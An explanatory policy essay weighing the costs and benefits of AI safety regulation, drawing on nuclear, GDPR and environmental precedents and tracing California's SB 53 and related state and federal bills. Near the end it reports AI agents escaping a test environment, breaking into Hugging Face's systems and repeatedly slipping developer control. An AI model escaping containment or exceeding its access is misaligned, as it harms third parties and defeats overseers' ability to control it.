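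The figure of 2.8 probably overstates the effect of regulation. Some of the plants still unfinished in 1979 were already in trouble, and slow projects get more expensive for many reasons. Utilities also had other reasons not to order reactors, since demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Regulation still probably explains a substantial part of the cost, though nobody has established how much. The nuclear case is stronger evidence that a regulatory system can go half a century without a major overhaul than it is of how much regulation adds to costs.

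The history of nuclear regulation applies to AI mainly as a warning about licences and about changing the rules midway. New requirements are more likely to arrive while a reactor is being built, which takes years, than while a model is being trained, which takes months. The most expensive nuclear requirements came after the accident at Three Mile Island, which suggests that a government that waits for a disaster may end up with worse rules than one that starts early with modest ones.

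### What other rules have cost

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect. Users lost little from this directly, because those apps accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage.

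The fall in new apps was more serious. Developers launched 47% fewer, and the number of new apps that later reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues use a model of consumer demand to estimate that users will eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. In return, the share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell from roughly 50% to 44%, though it was already falling before the law.

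As Janßen and colleagues acknowledge, the study has no control group because the law affected developers almost everywhere. Within a year, 42% of apps from EU developers had gone, compared with 38% to 50% of those from developers in six countries outside the EU. These similar rates are consistent with either a law that had worldwide effects or a different cause.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggest that Google's own technical standards caused apps to disappear from its store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer standards, and it began removing outdated ones in 2018. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect, while the total in Apple's store hardly changed.

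This criticism is strong against the figure for disappearing apps but weaker against the fall in new ones, because Janßen and colleagues found that launches also halved in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably did discourage new apps, but the 47% figure is uncertain.

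The GDPR applies to a hobbyist with one small app as well as to Google, but the state frontier laws largely spare small developers. The study is therefore better evidence about broad laws such as Colorado's original AI Act. It does show that repealing a law can leave some of its harm in place, since abolishing the GDPR wouldn't bring back the apps that nobody wrote in 2018.

Environmental rules are older, and economists have studied their effects on manufacturing in detail. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies that measured what happened after governments tightened these rules. They found real harm in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but this was small compared with the effects of other factors, such as transport costs and the skills of local workers.

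In 2005, American plants spent an average of 0.4% of their turnover on complying with environmental rules, while steelmakers and oil refineries spent about 1%. The largest productivity study in the review used 1.2 million observations of American plants. It compared polluting plants in strictly regulated counties with those under weaker rules or none, and found that strict regulation cut productivity by 4.8%, nearly all of it in the first year. Several other studies found that the effects on productivity faded within five years, which supports the version of the calculation where the yearly cost shrinks.

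Small average effects can hide large losses for particular people. One study in the review estimated that workers in newly regulated industries lost, in total, the equivalent of 20% of their earlier earnings. Dechezleprêtre and Sato also found no good evidence that regulation pays for itself by pushing companies to innovate. Regulation does lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but the savings from that technology haven't covered the cost.

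The review is reassuring about AI rules that resemble ordinary compliance work, but it offers less evidence about the loss that critics of AI regulation fear most, because studies of existing factories can't count a technology that nobody built. Even the compliance figures leave out companies that closed. AI development may also be easier to move than a steel mill. In New York State, strictly regulated counties attracted 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties, so the effects can be large when companies can escape a rule by moving a short distance. Companies could also escape a state frontier AI law by moving if it covered only companies based in that state.

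### How easily lawmakers have weakened AI rules

So far, AI rules have been easier to undo than nuclear rules. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty after less than 15 months, Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. If this record is a good guide, *q* is well below 50% for AI. If *q* were 10%, the danger would need a probability of 14.5% to justify the rule in the example.

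But these rules were all new. One was an executive order, and the other two were duties that companies did not yet have to meet. Removing a rule gets harder once people depend on it. The yearly audits in Illinois, for instance, will create work that auditors would lose if the state repealed the law. Large developers that have already paid to comply may want smaller rivals to face the same costs as those rivals grow. And if the public loses interest, a mediocre rule can survive because no one bothers to remove it.

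Supporters of regulation should also worry about this record. Trump revoked the reporting duty although nobody had shown that the dangers were imaginary. Easy repeal is useful only if lawmakers tend to remove the bad rules. A good safety rule may be especially vulnerable to repeal, because the companies that pay for it are easier to identify than the people it protects.

### Limiting how long a rule lasts

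Lawmakers can limit a rule from the start by including an expiry date, or sunset clause, which ends the rule unless they renew it. If the rule in the example expired after five years, it could cost at most 5 instead of 20. With *q* still at 50%, its expected cost would fall from 10.5 to 3, and the probability of danger needed to justify it would fall from 52.5% to 15%.

An expiry date can also end a useful rule. In July 2023 a federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists lapsed because the Senate didn't renew it, although the House had voted almost unanimously for renewal. If a federal AI law had an expiry date, 41 of the 100 senators could usually end it by blocking its renewal. Developers might also put off expensive safeguards as the date approached, hoping they would never be required.

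According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026), the NRC is adding expiry dates to several existing regulations, including some that it considers duplicates of others. These regulations will expire automatically on 8 January 2027. Ending a true duplicate loses nothing, so expiry dates are sensible for the duplicates if the commission has identified them correctly.

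The rest of the nuclear overhaul shows the risk of leaving everything for one big revision. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the commission 18 months to finish. In April the commission issued two rules to streamline environmental reviews, and in November it published stricter deadlines for licensing hearings. The deadlines are part of what National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls the biggest change to the commission's procedures since 2004.

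Another new rule lets companies reuse data from government reactor projects when they apply for a licence. The commission says this doesn't lower safety standards, but critics fear it could weaken independent oversight. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that one commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress the agency had lost its most experienced staff. An agency with a tight deadline and fewer experts is more likely to remove useful rules along with useless ones.

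A review clause requires officials to reassess a rule at set times, and the rule stays in force until someone changes it. This protects good rules better than an expiry date does, but legislators can ignore the review and leave a bad rule in place. California's SB 53 has a mild version, which requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. A stronger clause could require legislators to vote on the recommendations.

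Thresholds limit which companies a mistaken rule affects, but not how long the rule lasts. They can also become outdated as cheaper computing allows more companies to train models using over 10²⁶ operations, and as inflation lowers the real value of a $500 million revenue limit. Biden's order allowed the Secretary of Commerce to change the computing threshold without a new law. This power keeps a threshold current, but it also lets an official who opposes the rule raise the threshold until no company is covered.

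Laws that block regulation can also be mistakes, so they need the same limits. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state laws had no end date, so if it turned out to be a mistake, Congress would have to pass another law to undo it.

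## Whether an imperfect safety law is better than none

The third premise of the case for precaution is that lawmakers who reject a flawed safety law will probably end up with no law at all. Whether that is true depends on who governs. A state can reasonably wait if Congress and the president are about to pass something better, but if the president wants fewer rules, waiting may leave the state with no safety law.

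American lawyers have debated whether an imperfect safety law is better than none in response to two state bills. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models publish a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. New York's RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required a written safety plan and banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

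### The case against the two bills

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, opposed the New York bill in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025). He objected that words like "reasonable" have no agreed meaning in AI safety, so judges with little technical training would have to define them, and later courts might feel bound by their mistakes. He also argued that the bill's maximum fine for a first violation, $10 million, would be a routine expense for a large company but could ruin a small one. A short-staffed attorney general might also prefer to sue small companies because they have fewer lawyers.

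Frazier doubted that the bill's required yearly audits would work either, since few people are qualified to do them. If several states passed similar laws and their courts interpreted them differently, a company might need a separate auditor for each state. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thought the bill had some unclear definitions and could hurt smaller companies, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

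A year earlier, *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (2024) made similar complaints about an early draft of SB 1047. The draft would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" under oath that their models could not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. Ball and Rozenshtein, who wrote the paper, asked, for example, whether OpenAI would have "caused" the damage if a Russian speaker used ChatGPT to write a phishing email to an American power plant. They also doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit, could hire the experts it would need.

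Ball and Rozenshtein's main objection was that California's legislature could choose how much risk the whole country takes, because most leading AI companies are there, even though most Americans can't vote in the state. They suggested that Congress may have left AI models unregulated on purpose, since a group of senators had just published a plan that put enforcing existing laws first. They wanted Congress to stop states from regulating the models themselves but let them regulate many uses of AI.

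### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a law professor, answered all three critics in June 2025 in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025). He accepts that the bills had flaws, but argues that most of the objections would apply to any law. Every law contains some vague words, every attorney general has a limited staff, and any given fine hurts a small company more than a large one. These are reasons to reject a bill only if a better one is available.

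Salib is sceptical of most AI regulation, but he thought these two bills were better than average on the points critics raised. Both applied only to companies spending over $100 million on training, which excluded nearly all start-ups. Both let companies choose their own precautions, capped penalties and prevented private parties from suing.

He also thought it was too early to worry about a patchwork of state laws. No state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one couldn't conflict with any others. Other states could copy it, and if they instead passed badly written or conflicting laws, Congress could override them later. He saw little chance of a federal safety law under Trump, and the moratorium then before Congress would have stopped states from acting for ten years.

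Salib's reply works well against the complaints about vague terms and enforcement. It is weaker against Ball and Rozenshtein's main objection, that one state would be deciding for everyone, because a federal law would avoid that problem. But Congress makes national decisions by passing laws, and a plan published by a group of senators does not forbid California from acting. The Senate removed the moratorium a few weeks after Salib wrote, so Congress had considered stopping the states but had not done so.

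Ball and Rozenshtein had also anticipated the suggestion that Congress could wait and override bad state laws later. They argued that AI companies plan investments years ahead, so even a few years under a bad law could do lasting damage.

### Comparing the choices over four years

Suppose a state can pass a law with a net benefit of 1 unit a year, or 4 units over four years. The state could instead wait for a federal law worth 1.5 units a year. If that law has a 20% chance of arriving after three years, it would be in force for at most one of the four years, so the expected benefit of waiting is at most 0.2 × 1.5 × 1, or 0.3 units.

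The table also includes the possibilities that passing the first law prevents the better one, for instance because lawmakers think they have dealt with the problem, or that the better law replaces the first.

| What lawmakers expect | Wait | Pass now, blocking the better law | Pass now, replacing it if the better law arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a better law after three years | 0.3 | 4 | 4.1 |
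| 80% chance of a better law after one year | 3.6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Certainty of a better law after one year | 4.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 20% chance after three years, and the first law does harm of 0.5 a year | 0.3 | −2 | −1.6 |

A federal government that wants to speed up AI makes the top row more realistic, but passing the law now is still better than waiting, even with an 80% chance of a better law after a year. If the first law would block the better one, waiting is the better choice only when the better law is very likely and will come soon. Even if the better law were certain to pass, it would have to arrive within 16 months.

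Whether the first law blocks a better one matters more over longer periods. If a better law had a 90% chance of arriving after three years, waiting for it would be the better choice over periods longer than about 12 years. But if the better law can replace the first, passing the first law now is better as long as it does more good than harm.

This reasoning supports state laws more than it supports a federal law that preempts them, because a state law can't stop Congress or another state from passing a better one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act the best federal framework for frontier safety introduced so far, but thinks the June draft would have done more harm than good. Its broad preemption would have blocked the stronger state laws he expects in 2027 to 2029, and he fears that Congress would then have left an inadequate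 framework in place.

### How a weak rule could make AI less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe one way a safety rule could do harm. They model two companies. One makes a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The companies and a regulator act in order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the maker, the adapter or both.
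2. The companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The maker pays to bring the model up to some level of safety.
4. The adapter pays to make it safer still, or gives up, in which case neither company earns anything.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the product's final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If two companies split the revenue evenly and there is no regulation, each does best by adding 0.25. Safety and revenue are then both 0.5, so each company receives 0.25, spends 0.25² (0.0625), and makes a profit of 0.1875.

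Suppose the regulator requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 but requires nothing of the maker. The maker can stop spending on safety, because the adapter has to reach 0.49 regardless. Doing all the safety work costs the adapter 0.2401, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The maker earns 0.245 for no effort, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

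That drop is small, but it can be larger. With an even split, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by nearly a quarter. Safety can also fall when the split is uneven. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies bargain over the revenue and the maker ends up with 88% of it, but safety still falls to 0.49. A minimum at or above the level companies would reach without regulation can't lower safety in this way.

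Minimum safety levels for both companies can help everyone. If the maker has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. Compared with no regulation, safety doubles and both companies make more money.

The two companies could not have achieved this with an informal promise. Once the maker had added 0.5, the adapter could earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the maker with just 0.125. Each company can safely invest because the law stops the other from cutting back. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

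The state frontier laws regulate the companies that make the models, so they are not the kind of rule that backfires here. In a simulation with one maker and three adapters, regulating the maker alone slightly improved the safety of all three products. Ball and Rozenshtein's proposal is closer to the kind that backfires. Only the adapters have duties if states may regulate just the uses of AI and Congress never regulates the models.

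The model assumes that customers will pay for safety. A hospital might pay more for a screening tool that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers would pay more for an AI system that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. If companies do little about that danger without regulation, a weak rule can't displace much safety work. The finding that a weak rule can backfire is therefore more relevant to rules for ordinary products than to laws on catastrophic risk.

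### Rules that aim at the wrong danger

A rule could also do harm by diverting safety researchers from more serious risks. The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates this with a story about a researcher who suspects that her company's new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has fully explored. A government agency won't let the company launch the model until it gets better at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, so her manager tells her to work only on that. Everyone in the story knows the rules are out of date, but nobody has begun to change them.

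According to the essay, real rules are likely to have this effect, though usually less visibly. Researchers disagree so much about what AI safety requires that legislators are likely to pick the wrong requirements. The essay compares this to institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people.

The argument is convincing for a licence that depends on passing a fixed list of tests. It also depends on the company not hiring more people to do the extra work, which is plausible if few people have the necessary skills. The argument applies less to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which let companies write their own safety plans. SB 53 creates some paperwork, such as a quarterly report to the state summarizing the catastrophic risks from models a company uses internally, but it doesn't require a safety team to study face recognition instead of biological weapons.

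This freedom also makes it easy for a company to do very little safety work. Bullock reports that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. A more detailed law could require more, but legislators might choose the wrong work to require.

### What happened after the debate

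Salib's forecast about Congress has held up so far. Since he wrote, California, New York and Illinois have adopted frontier safety laws, while Congress has passed none. In September 2026, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* found that none of the bills split from the Great American AI Act had reached the House floor, and that the FRONTIER Act had not yet had a hearing. In early December, Keith reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law. A state that decided in June 2025 to wait for Congress would by then have waited about 18 months, longer than the 16 months in the four-year comparison.

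States also copied each other, as Salib had predicted. Bullock describes the transparency rules in the three laws as substantially identical. Frazier's fear of having a different auditor for every state hasn't really been tested, because only Illinois's law requires audits.

But Salib also warned that if bills like SB 1047 and RAISE failed, the likely result would be a worse law or none. California passed SB 53 only a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor signed a milder RAISE Act than the bill Frazier had criticised, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation instead of $10 million and no compulsory audit. A state legislature can try again the following year, so rejecting a flawed bill does not necessarily leave the state without a law for long.

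People disagree about whether California gained from the delay. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, says Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down in an emergency (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to require both (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

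The federal government could restrict AI models even without a federal safety law. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that officials made up this policy on short notice, relied on powers that Congress had not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. Even a company that dislikes regulation might therefore prefer an imperfect law with known rules to sudden action by an alarmed government that has no such law.

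### SB 53 in its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of SB 53's main purposes is to give governments better evidence about AI's dangers before they write stronger rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the state checks what they say. If this works, even a weak law is valuable because it helps legislators write the next one.

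In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, the state had not yet released its official incident reporting system, though it had published contact details for companies to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*.

A much bigger problem emerged in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for a compulsory report, Pho found. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what the law counts as a critical safety incident:

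- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

Stealing another company's data without injuring anyone is not on the list. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it themselves. The law therefore did not guarantee a report of the kind of incident most useful for writing better rules.

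California did act, but apparently not under SB 53. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants $2,500 for each violation it proves and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

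The lawsuit gives some support to Ball and Rozenshtein, who thought general laws about conduct could deal with some of AI's dangers. It also shows the limits of that approach, because Bonta could sue only after the attack. A duty to report earlier losses of control might have warned the state in time to demand better safeguards.

Frazier expected an attorney general to pursue the smallest companies, but Bonta sued one of the largest. A year earlier, Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). One lawsuit is not much evidence about how states will enforce these laws, especially since the suit relies on other laws.

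There is also no sign so far that SB 53 has driven investors away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, more than all other states combined. Investors might have put in more without the law, but this is not the lasting damage that Ball and Rozenshtein feared. However, they were writing about SB 1047, a stricter bill.

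SB 53 also hasn't stopped California from seeking stronger rules. In August OpenAI, which had criticized SB 1047, asked the state to make companies monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors, including rules against conflicts of interest. These laws may eventually ease the shortage of auditors that worried Frazier, but they don't require developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

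On 18 November Newsom released proposals that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training and before release, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. It could also limit companies' use of AI to design its own successors. Supporters of SB 53 can point to these proposals as evidence that a modest first law leads to a better one. Someone who shares Ball and Rozenshtein's view would see one state taking more and more control of a national industry.
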